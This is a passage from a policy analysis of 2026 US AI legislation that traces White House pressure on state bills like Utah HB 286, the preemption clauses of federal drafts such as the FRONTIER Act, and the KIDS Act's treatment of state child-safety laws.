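Minnesota is a harder case for her. Its ban applies to companies, so her first reason does not fit it well. The political risk should still have discouraged the department. Minnesota's lawmakers passed the ban 197 to 1 in combined votes, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, and the state defended it as a response to a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material. The department filed anyway, though it did not join the suit or ask the judge to block the ban. It could also have argued that the exemption did not apply, since the ban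 protects adults as well as children.

The department may be choosing cases based more on who is suing than on what the law covers. In both cases, it entered the litigation after a large AI company had sued. If that pattern continues, laws that impose costs on such companies will be at much greater risk than laws that punish individual users, even when both protect children. The White House's opposition to Utah House Bill 286, which would have placed child-safety duties on large AI developers, is consistent with this.

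## White House pressure on state legislatures in 2026

Bullock expected the threat of lost federal grants to deter some states even if a court later rejected it. The 2026 legislative sessions were the first test of that prediction. White House officials discussed AI bills with lawmakers in at least six Republican-led states. Several of those bills, including some with protections for children, failed or became much narrower, but most also had other opponents.

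| State and bill | Federal involvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utah House Bill 286 | Memo calling the bill "unfixable", calls to the sponsor | Died in the House |
| Florida "AI Bill of Rights" | Contact with the House speaker | Passed the Senate, no House vote |
| Tennessee Senate Bill 2171 | Call to the sponsor | Sponsor removed the rules on advanced models |
| Nebraska Legislative Bill 1083 | Talks with lawmakers | Narrowed to chatbots |
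| Missouri Senate Bill 1012 | Call with the sponsor, fears for broadband money | Passed the Senate, died in a House committee |
| Louisiana, seven bills | Calls with the Senate president, fears for broadband money | Sponsors shelved them |

### Utah House Bill 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work for Google, introduced the bill in January 2026. It applied mainly to "large frontier developers", companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It would have required each developer to publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone release a biological weapon (Utah Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, 2026).

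A developer would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with at least a million monthly users that was likely to attract minors. The plan would have had to describe how the company assessed and reduced the risk that the chatbot would injure a minor or cause one severe emotional distress through behavior that would count as intentional or reckless in a human. Developers would have had 15 days to report safety incidents to the state. Fines would have been up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

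A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286, an AI transparency bill. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a memo to the state Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore. The one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but gives no legal argument and does not mention federal money. Officials had already spent about two weeks urging the bill's sponsor, Fiefia, to drop it without proposing any changes that would satisfy them, according to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026).

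The bill never reached the Senate. The House postponed the floor vote, sent the bill back to the Rules Committee on March 3 and then filed it with the bills that had not passed, according to a tracker run by the Better Utah Institute. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had created enough confusion "to doom" the bill (Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)).

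The memo is the most likely reason that a bill with unanimous committee support never got a floor vote, though the bill might have failed in the Senate anyway. Three weeks before the memo, Cullimore told the Deseret News (2026) that the bill would influence how companies build future models, while Utah preferred to regulate the effects of existing ones. He also worried that it could conflict with the executive order. Governor Spencer Cox does not seem to have been an obstacle, since he had said that AI regulation should be left to the states, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

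Fiefia's other AI bill, House Bill 438, was a child-safety measure that failed even though the White House sent no memo against it. It would have required companion chatbots to block content harmful to minors and remind them every three hours that they were talking to an AI. Cullimore was its Senate sponsor. The House passed it 68 to 1, but the Senate rejected it 12 to 15 on March 5, according to the Better Utah Institute. The dispute over House Bill 286 may have made some senators wary of House Bill 438, but the voting record doesn't show why they opposed it.

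### Whether the Utah memo broke the child-safety promise

ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, cited the memo as proof that the administration's promises to protect children were "lip service". The memo did not legally breach the order's child-safety exemption, which covers only the recommendation to Congress. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that David Sacks had separately said on X that preemption would not affect generally applicable laws, such as those requiring platforms to protect children from predators or sexually explicit material. House Bill 286 fell outside that assurance too, because it applied only to AI companies and its child protection plans concerned injury and distress.

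The administration could also argue that the bill was mainly about frontier AI. Axios noted that the bill echoed California's transparency law for frontier developers, which Sacks had criticized. Much of the bill concerned weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping human control, and even the child protection plans applied only to the largest developers.

This argument explains why the White House opposed the bill, but not why it refused to negotiate. The child protection plan had its own section and definitions, so Fiefia could have kept it and deleted the rest. Two months later, the White House asked for that kind of change in Tennessee. A White House official told NPR that the White House had never told a state it could not enact child safety protections, but did not address the Utah memo (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). The official's claim may be literally true,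 but opposing the whole bill put its protections for children at risk.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, thinks the administration wanted to block strong laws in Republican states because they would set a higher standard for a national framework, making a weak one harder to pass. That would explain the refusal to negotiate, but Toscano was inferring the motive from the administration's actions.

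### Tennessee and Nebraska

The clearest evidence that the White House changed a bill comes from Tennessee, where the sponsor said so publicly. Republican Senator Ken Yager's bill would have required safety plans from developers of advanced models and protected children who use chatbots. On April 7, he told a committee that he had amended it "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. The new version covered "only chatbots" and no longer regulated companies simply for developing frontier models, according to Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026).

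Republican Senator Tanya Storer's Nebraska bill on transparency and risk management also became a chatbot bill. Some of Axios' sources described the talks in both states as pressure to weaken or abandon the legislation. A source familiar with the talks called them part of broader conversations about the president's priorities.

Both states dropped the rules on advanced models but kept the chatbot rules. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes this as the administration's general approach, blocking safety rules like California's while letting states regulate companion chatbots. By April, then, the White House was applying the exemption more consistently than it had in Utah.

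### Florida

Florida Governor Ron DeSantis promoted an "AI Bill of Rights" that would have required a parent's consent for minors to open companion chatbot accounts. It would also have affirmed existing protections against AI-generated pornography and barred state agencies from using Chinese AI tools. The state Senate passed it 35 to 2, according to The Capitolist's *DeSantis' artificial intelligence regulations stall in House*.

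The White House contacted Florida House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican, and his staff about opposing Governor Ron DeSantis's AI safeguards bill, sources told The Daily Signal. A White House official replied that the White House supports AI regulation that protects minors, and called any report to the contrary "fatally flawed". Perez said the federal government should have "first dibs" on AI and never brought the bill to a vote. DeSantis put AI on the agenda of a special session in April, and the Senate passed the bill again. *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Perez refused to take it up because no House member had filed a version.

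Perez probably would have stopped the bill even if the White House had not contacted him. A source close to the House leadership said he already opposed it by then. He was also feuding with DeSantis, and he shelved the governor's proposal on vaccine exemptions the same day as the AI bill, according to the Miami Herald. Andreessen Horowitz's super PAC, Leading the Future, endorsed Perez a week before the special session. He had already refused to hold a vote in March, so the endorsement cannot explain his original decision.

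### Missouri and the broadband money

Republican Senator Joe Nicola's bill would have made people and companies legally responsible for harm caused by AI systems, and barred AI from legal personhood. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* would also have made it a felony to disclose or threaten to disclose an intimate deepfake. On the Senate floor, Republican Brad Hudson added an amendment to require age checks to restrict minors' use of chatbots, and to ban chatbots likely to encourage minors to harm themselves or engage in sexual conduct.

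Debate then turned to the executive order, which Republican Senator Jamie Burger read aloud in full. Senators feared losing nearly $900 million in broadband funds, the difference between Missouri's $1.7 billion award and its $814 million construction plan, according to the Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026). Nicola replied that "an executive order is not law", but his bill stalled.

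Missouri might not have received the money anyway. The federal broadband agency had postponed its guidance on how states could spend the leftover funds, and a bill in the US Senate would have returned them to the Treasury. The agency had also delayed its definition of an "onerous" AI law. Its chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said it meant to target only a "handful" that directly affect AI development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Until the agency named those laws, legislators could argue that almost any AI bill put the funding at risk.

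Nicola called Alex Meyer, the White House director of intergovernmental affairs, to defend the bill. Nicola said Meyer found it too broad and some penalties "a bit steep" (Mitchell, 2026, *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*). Nicola was willing to soften the rules for developers but wanted to keep holding people accountable for deepfakes.

The fear of losing money had delayed the bill, but the Senate passed a revised version on May 6. Six days later a House committee rejected it, according to FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*. The vote was unanimous, the Columbia Missourian reported, and came after the state chamber of commerce complained of drafting errors and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity called the bill overly broad.

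The technology trade association NetChoice also testified against the bill, arguing in *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026) that the chatbot section was vague enough to cover a customer service bot and that damages of $1,000 per violation could cost a large platform billions. NetChoice did not mention the executive order or broadband funding. Democrats on the committee also voted against the bill, so business opposition and poor drafting explain its defeat better than loyalty to the president does.

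The Missouri House voted 145 to 3 for House Bill 1887, which targeted people who share, or threaten to share, deepfakes of children or intimate deepfakes of adults without their consent. It would also have added AI-generated images to the state's definition of child pornography and required platforms to offer a way to have such images removed, according to KBIA's *Missouri moves to protect minors from AI deepfakes* (2026). BillSponsor's *Missouri House Bill 1887* lists no Senate vote, and the last action it lists is from April 27. The bill had become a large package that included a ban on social media for children under 16 without a parent's permission, which may have made it harder to pass.

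### Louisiana

The strongest evidence that the funding threat alone deterred legislation comes from Louisiana, where lawmakers had proposed nearly 20 AI bills. Six legislators confirmed they were shelving a total of seven, according to the Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). Republican Representative Vincent Cox said Governor Jeff Landry's office had asked him to drop two. He said he liked his bill, but "rural Louisiana needs that broadband money". The state stood to lose roughly $800 million, according to The Center Square.

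One bill that would have limited how chatbots interact with children was shelved even though the White House's legislative framework, published on March 20, had said Congress should not stop states from protecting children. It is unclear whether federal officials objected to this bill in particular. Landry's office may just have been cautious, and his spokeswoman declined to say whether he had asked legislators to withdraw bills. The Pelican Institute, a conservative think tank close to Landry, had also urged legislators to back off.

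Bills on sexual images fared better. The House unanimously approved a ban on distributing AI-generated images of nude or nearly nude minors. The Senate unanimously approved two bills against using minors' images to train AI to create sexual content. When the Illuminator reported on the withdrawals in April, no other AI bills had received a floor vote in either chamber.

### Laws that states enacted anyway

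In March, Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Republican-led states were failing to advance AI legislation. But by mid-June, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon were among the states that had passed chatbot laws that year. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are conservative states with large rural populations, which should have made them among the most vulnerable to threats to their broadband funding.

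States also passed laws that the administration had more reason to dislike. Minnesota banned nudification services in May. Illinois legislators approved a bill on independent audits of large AI developers, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, according to Morrison Foerster. Both states have Democratic governors, who had less reason than Landry to follow the White House's wishes.

It is hard to tell how many deepfake laws states enacted in 2026. MultiState's count in June was slightly higher than Ballotpedia's in January, but the two organizations compile their lists separately, so the difference does not show how many states acted. Most states had such laws before the order, so the administration had few new ones to deter.

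The administration seems to have left the new chatbot laws alone. When reporters asked about state bills, the White House praised its own framework and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but no state law. The Justice Department did, however, criticize Minnesota's ban in court in August. No state is known to have lost broadband money over an AI law.

Chatbot laws may also be weaker than they look for reasons unrelated to the order. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write state rules that exempted some of their key products. A law that the White House leaves alone may already reflect what companies were willing to accept.

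### Bills that nobody introduced

Any count of failed bills may understate the order's effect, because a legislator who read the order in December and decided not to draft a bill would leave no public record.

The order appears to have deterred few legislators from filing AI bills. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy nonprofit, told AP that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including bills by Republicans. Louisiana lawmakers filed theirs after the order and withdrew them only once they heard objections. In March, 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump to protest the pressure on Utah and other states.

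The order may have had an effect even though the total number of bills rose. Public concern about AI was growing, so legislators might have introduced even more bills without the order. The order may also have led them to write narrower bills. AP found that the 2026 bills were more targeted than earlier efforts, but it linked the change to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader bills, which they began doing before the order.

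Legislators' explanations are useful but imperfect evidence. A sponsor whose bill failed may prefer to blame Washington, and an opponent may find it easier to cite broadband money than to argue against protecting children. Yager's account is more reliable than most because he had accepted the change he was explaining and still supported the bill. A better test would compare similar bills in states with large and small amounts of leftover broadband money, before and after the order. The 2026 sessions alone aren't enough for this comparison, because states also differed in their governors, legislative leaders and lobbying.

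## What the 2026 federal AI bills would override and what they would spare

Because an executive order cannot preempt state law, the White House also asked Congress for a statute in 2026. Congress has not passed one, but members of both parties have written proposals. Between June and July, the planned override in the House narrowed from all state laws on developing AI models to three duties on developers, and the exemption for child-safety laws became more explicit.

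| Proposal | What states could not do | Duration | What it would spare for children | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 20 | Impose "undue burdens" on AI or regulate its development | No end date | Generally applicable laws protecting children | Recommendation only |
| Blackburn draft, March 18 | Probably regulate catastrophic risk and some digital replicas | Unclear | Generally applicable laws | Discussion draft |
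| Great American AI Act, June 4 | Specifically regulate the development of AI models | Three years | Laws on the use and deployment of AI, with no separate clause on children | Draft, followed by a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Put new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date | Laws protecting minors, named as a category | In House committees |
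| Senate draft, September | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Not known to be introduced |

### The White House framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the recommendation to Congress that the December 2025 order called for. It lists goals for legislation and has no legal effect, but it is the best public guide to what President Trump would want in a bill before signing it.

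Its general rule is that Congress should "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". It also proposes three specific limits on the states:

- They should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon".
- They should not unduly burden people's use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it.
- They should not penalize AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

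States could still regulate data center zoning, set rules for their own use of AI, and enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers and users.

The framework asks Congress not to stop states from enforcing "generally applicable laws protecting children". Its example is a ban on CSAM, which states could go on enforcing when the images come from AI. This request clearly covers a CSAM statute that treats photographs and AI images alike.

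The assurance is still narrower than the one in the December order, which would spare state AI laws relating to "child safety protections" whether or not they were generally applicable. A law written only for companion chatbots fits the order's wording much better than the framework's. The framework's list of powers states would keep includes "particular laws to protect children". That phrase could mean child-safety statutes of any kind, but it appears as an example of laws of general applicability, so it has the same ambiguity as the list in the Cruz–Blackburn compromise.

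Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found no cases that do much to clarify what "generally applicable" would mean for AI preemption. Courts might not settle the term's meaning until years after Congress acted.

The framework praises the TAKE IT DOWN Act for protecting adult victims of deepfakes as well as children, but it does not mention state deepfake laws that protect adults. The limit on penalizing developers could also weaken protection for victims of any age. Nudification services make images at a user's request, so a company that built its own model could argue that a state was punishing it for the user's conduct.

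In return, Congress would require AI services likely to attract minors to check users' ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It would avoid "open-ended liability" and would not create a new agency to write AI rules. Families might therefore gain federal protections they could not easily enforce in court.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

Sen. Marsha Blackburn abandoned her 2025 compromise with Cruz because she wanted federal protections in place before Congress blocked state laws. Her 2026 proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, combines those protections with preemption of state laws. Her office's release, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the proposal as a way to codify the December order and create "one rulebook" for AI.

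The draft includes the Kids Online Safety Act, requirements for chatbots, and a duty on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and private individuals could sue over defective AI systems. The draft is much closer to what child-safety groups wanted than the White House framework, which warns against open-ended liability.

The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's analysis *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*. Repeal would remove the federal statute that most threatens state laws requiring platforms to take down images. Although the bill is meant to replace state rules, it could therefore give states more power over takedowns than they have now.

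The override is modest. According to the summary from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, the act "does not preempt any generally applicable law that may address artificial intelligence". The law firm Barnes & Thornburg concluded that many state laws on consumer protection, transparency and algorithmic accountability might survive, and warned clients not to drop their state compliance programs.

An earlier outline, from December 2025, was more specific. It would have preempted state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and "largely" preempted those on digital replicas, according to the National Law Review. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of someone's voice or appearance, which in the ordinary sense includes a sexual deepfake, so the meaning of "largely" could decide whether a victim still had a claim under state law. Sen. Marsha Blackburn was still seeking support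 for a discussion draft on April 22, according to her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026).

### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). They and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

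The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits. In exchange, states could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). The phrase "continue in effect" would have covered existing laws.

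The bar would have expired three years after enactment. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists three exemptions: generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. It describes the bar as covering laws "specifically targeting" model development, which is looser than the clause because a law can regulate an activity without being aimed at it.

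Neither the clause nor the exemptions mentioned children. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said it preserved "the ability of states and parents to protect children", in a statement that Representative Jay Obernolte's office published in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would preserve that ability for states only if courts treated child-safety laws as rules about deployment.

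Critics doubted that the draft would spare state child-safety laws. It defined development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including setting training goals, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that state rules on CSAM, intimate images and chatbots all reach this stage, because a company can comply only by training its model differently.

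Bullock made the argument more carefully, placing "specifically regulating" somewhere between two existing standards. Some federal statutes broadly preempt any state law "relating to" a subject. The federal anti-spam law preempts only laws that "expressly" regulate its subject, so a court looks at the state law's text. No existing preemption statute uses "specifically regulating".

Courts deciding preemption cases have often looked past the wording of state laws to their practical effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law protected from state rules. Bullock expected courts to treat AI laws the same way, so that a state law companies could realistically obey only by changing how they train models would probably be preempted, even if it was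 written for companies that run chatbots. He thought the draft would almost certainly preempt a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce CSAM, and might preempt many state chatbot laws.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the newsletter Out of Control, objected that Bullock had overlooked the word "model". The draft defined an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights" learned in training. A chatbot or image app is a system built around a model, and the draft expressly preserved state laws on systems and products after a model's deployment. The Texas ban covers systems, and the state cannot seek penalties over undeployed ones. Companies can also comply with most chatbot laws through filters, age settings, model instructions and human review, without retraining the model.

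Out of Control gives the better reading of the draft. It also exposes a weakness in ARI's argument, since a company can block requests for sexual images and scan the output without changing the model. But filters offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters. Most of what the developer can do to prevent such images therefore happens before release.

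The critics had a stronger case on laws about training data. In an open letter quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the draft would override measures on models trained on "child abuse content". Choosing training data is part of developing a model, so the draft would override such a law even under the narrow reading, unless the law counted as generally applicable.

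The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* placed the draft between these positions. It considered the bar far narrower than the 2025 moratorium but found the line between development and deployment hard to draw for laws that require changes to training or testing before release. Companies could have used that uncertainty to delay enforcement, as with the 2025 burden test.

The draft also drew opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock thought many critics, including child-safety advocates, would drop their objections if the sponsors limited preemption to state laws on catastrophic risk. That would replace state rules with federal rules on the same subject. The sponsors' next bill came close to this approach.

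### Barring laws by subject and by target

A preemption clause can bar state laws by subject (the activity they regulate) or by target (the people and companies they bind). In AI law, the main targets are developers who build models, deployers who offer them in products, and users.

The 2025 House moratorium applied to state laws on AI in general, including rules for developers, deployers and users, so laws on sexual images needed an exemption to survive. The Great American AI Act was much narrower and applied to laws on model development. A state law against possessing AI-generated CSAM would not have needed an exemption from it, because possessing an image is not developing a model.

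The White House framework would limit states' ability to penalize developers for other people's conduct, whatever the topic of the state law, but would leave states free to punish the user.

If a state ordered companies to keep abuse images out of their training data, a federal bar on state laws about model development would block the order for everyone who trains a model, including a university. A federal bar on state laws that bind developers would block it too, but might also block rules unrelated to training, such as a requirement that developers answer complaints from victims.

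If a clause preempts state laws by subject, courts must decide what a law is really about, as in the argument over the word "model". A clause that preempts laws by whom they regulate leaves courts to decide how to treat companies with two roles. For example, xAI both trains the model behind Grok and runs the chatbot, so a clause protecting developers could also protect xAI as an operator unless Congress limited it to development work.

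Congress can reduce both problems by preempting a state law only if it regulates a listed subject and places the duty on a listed kind of company. Most laws on sexual deepfakes would not meet both conditions, so they would survive without a carve-out.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act takes that approach. The same six members who had released the June draft introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under section 9(b), no state may adopt or enforce a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in any of three subject areas. The text, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office as *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines them in detail:

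- **Risk transparency:** telling a state or the public how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.
- **Outside audits:** having someone other than the developer check its handling of those risks.
- **Incident reporting:** reporting safety or security incidents to a government, such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over one.

A catastrophic risk must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Sexual images of children do not meet that definition, so most state laws against them fall outside section 9(b).

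Section 9(c) then lists four kinds of law that states may still adopt and enforce:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- laws on the use or deployment of AI, provided that they put no duties on developers over building, testing or releasing models;
- laws on the "protection of minors from harms arising from the use of AI systems";
- rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

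The clause on minors lists examples including age verification, parental controls, sexually explicit content, and content that promotes self-harm or facilitates exploitation. The list ends with "similar matters", so it is not exhaustive.

This is the strongest child-safety exemption in any of the proposals with a public text. It has no burden test like the one that undid the Cruz–Blackburn compromise, and it covers laws that are not generally applicable. It also lacks the condition attached to deployment laws, so a state could apparently require a developer to report incidents that harm children, even though incident reporting is otherwise a barred subject.

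The bill has no equivalent clause for adults. The omission doesn't affect laws that punish people for making or sharing sexual deepfakes, because those laws impose none of the three duties. It could matter if a state required AI companies to report deepfakes of adults. The bill bars state rules on reporting "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", a phrase not limited to catastrophic harm. A company could cite it against such a law, though the state could answer that the bill's examples concern very different dangers.

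Another weak point is that section 9 does not define the word "new" in section 9(b). If it refers to laws that states pass after the federal one, existing state laws on frontier AI would survive. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, and all three had passed before the sponsors introduced the bill. "New" more likely means a duty beyond those in federal law, but a court would have to decide.

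The bill also protects more developers than it regulates. Section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, unless they only deploy it. The federal duties apply only to frontier developers, who have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties apply only to those that spend the most. A smaller developer could therefore be free of both state and federal rules on catastrophic-risk transparency.

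Unlike the June draft, section 9 has no end date. The sponsors gave up most of the scope of preemption but made the rest permanent. State attorneys general who opted in could sue under the federal law for up to $1 million per violation per day.

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan listed no further action as of September. Trahan's November 19 revisions would defer more to the states by letting stronger state laws stand. On the barred subjects, a state would no longer need an exemption to go further than Congress.

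### Senate talks and the SAFE AI Act outline

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have worked on a separate, unpublished draft. It would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters.

Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties were considering introducing an AI safety bill as early as mid-September. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go but still considered it the most likely route to action in 2026. The senators are not known to have introduced it.

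Without a text, it is impossible to tell whether the draft overrides state laws by subject or by target, or whether it spares those protecting children. The wording is especially important because Cruz and Klobuchar are involved. Cruz wrote the burden test into the 2025 compromise, and Klobuchar's state is defending its nudification ban in court.

The SAFE AI Act is even less developed. It is an outline, without operative language that a court could apply to a state statute.

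### What the new Congress changes

Like the DEFIANCE Act, these proposals will lapse if Congress does not pass them by January 3, 2027, which leaves about four weeks. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, said the bill could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law", according to Representative Jay Obernolte's office.

When Democrats take over the House, they will choose its committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Republicans will no longer be able to pass preemption on their own. They tried to pass the 2025 moratorium through reconciliation, but reconciliation bills must also pass the House.

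The change does not rule out preemption altogether. Trahan, Subramanyam and Scott Peters of California, all Democrats, sponsored both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act. But other Democrats thought the June draft too weak, and Bullock reports that a House Democratic commission on AI said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Trahan's November revisions suggest that a Democratic bill might begin with federal duties on the largest developers, without limiting how strict state laws can be.

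Such a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate under the usual rules. In its framework, the White House asks for a single national standard in place of "fifty discordant ones", which a federal floor would not provide, so Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If there is a stalemate, state laws will most likely remain in force, subject to the First Amendment and Section 230.

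House Democrats would have more leverage over a narrow deal, such as a version of the FRONTIER Act or a trade attaching preemption to children's online safety rules, which members discussed in June 2026. They could insist on a clause protecting state laws on minors and reject a burden test. They could also hold hearings on the Justice Department's part in the Minnesota case, but they could not stop the department from filing briefs, because the president controls it.

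Republicans could also try to add preemption to the annual defense bill before January, as they did unsuccessfully in 2025, but it is unclear whether they will. A late addition would again give child-safety groups little time to check its exemptions.

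## Children's online safety bills and the trade for preemption

Congress could also displace state child-safety laws by passing federal ones. An AI bill can leave state protections for children alone, but a federal bill on age checks or chatbots regulates the same conduct as the state laws, so its drafters must decide whether states may go further. The House made that decision twice in 2026, in two versions of the KIDS Act (H.R. 7757). Meanwhile, the White House offered to back several children's bills if Congress would override some state AI laws.

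### The March version of the KIDS Act

Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the KIDS Act on March 3. His committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7757* (2026), set rules for companies on six subjects, each with its own preemption clause.

| Subject | Federal rule in the March text | State laws it would have overridden |
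|---|---|---|
| Pornography sites | Check users' ages and keep minors out | Any that require these sites to check ages |
| Social media | Default safeguards and tools for parents | Only those that conflict with the federal rule |
| Messaging | No disappearing messages for under-17s, no direct messages for under-13s, parental controls for teens | Bans on messaging for under-13s, and any rules on parental controls for teens |
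| Market research on minors | Banned, with exceptions | Any that regulate it |
| Online video games | Parental limits on chat, switched on by default | Any that regulate the same safeguards |
| Chatbots | Disclosures, crisis resources, advice to take breaks | Only those that conflict with the federal rule |

On four of the six subjects, the clause covered every state law of the kind described, even one identical to the federal rule or stricter. States could not "prescribe, maintain, enforce, or continue in effect" such a law, so the clause would have preempted existing statutes too. Texas would have lost its age-check law for pornography sites, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, even though the federal rule was very similar.

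Each clause exempted contract, tort, trespass and product liability law, statutes that create a remedy or penalty for criminal conduct, and generally applicable consumer protection laws. None of these exceptions clearly covers the Texas law, which applies only to certain websites and carries civil penalties.

The four broad clauses could also have kept blocking state rules after a court struck down the federal ones. The clauses were separate from the federal rules, and the bill had a severability section, which tells courts to keep the rest of a statute when they strike down one part. A court could therefore have struck down the ban on disappearing messages under the First Amendment but kept the bar on state rules about parental controls. The risk was smaller for age checks on pornography sites, because the Supreme Court had already upheld a similar rule.

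### The version that the House passed

House Democrats objected to how the bill treated privacy and state laws, and key members announced a compromise on June 22, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). Republican leaders needed Democratic votes because they brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. The House passed it on June 29 by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026), 11 votes more than it needed.

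The new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), replaced all six preemption clauses with one. Under section 704, the act overrides a state law "only to the extent" that the two conflict. The section exempts contract, tort and product liability law, as well as any state law that "provides greater protection to minors" than the act does. The act would also replace the preemption clause in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 with the same wording.

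The Congressional Research Service calls the result a "federal floor" and expects courts to apply the usual tests for conflict preemption, including the obstacle test. The second exception applies "notwithstanding" the general rule on conflicts, so a more protective state law should survive the argument that it upsets a balance Congress struck. Without the exception, companies could have argued this against almost any stricter state rule.

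Some federal rules became weaker at the same time. The ban on disappearing messages turned into controls that teenagers manage themselves, and the ban on direct messages for children under 13 turned into a setting for parents. But states could enact the original bans, which the March text would have prevented for children under 13.

The federal rules became stricter in another respect. Under the March version, a company had duties toward a minor only if it knew the user's age or deliberately avoided finding out. The House text extends the duties on social media, games and chatbots to cases where the company "should have known". The Congressional Research Service expects courts to ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned, which is much easier to prove.

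The June text also dropped the separate exception for criminal laws. That should matter little for state laws on AI-generated CSAM, because none of the duties the act puts on companies conflicts with a ban on making, possessing or sharing such images.

### One chatbot rule under each text

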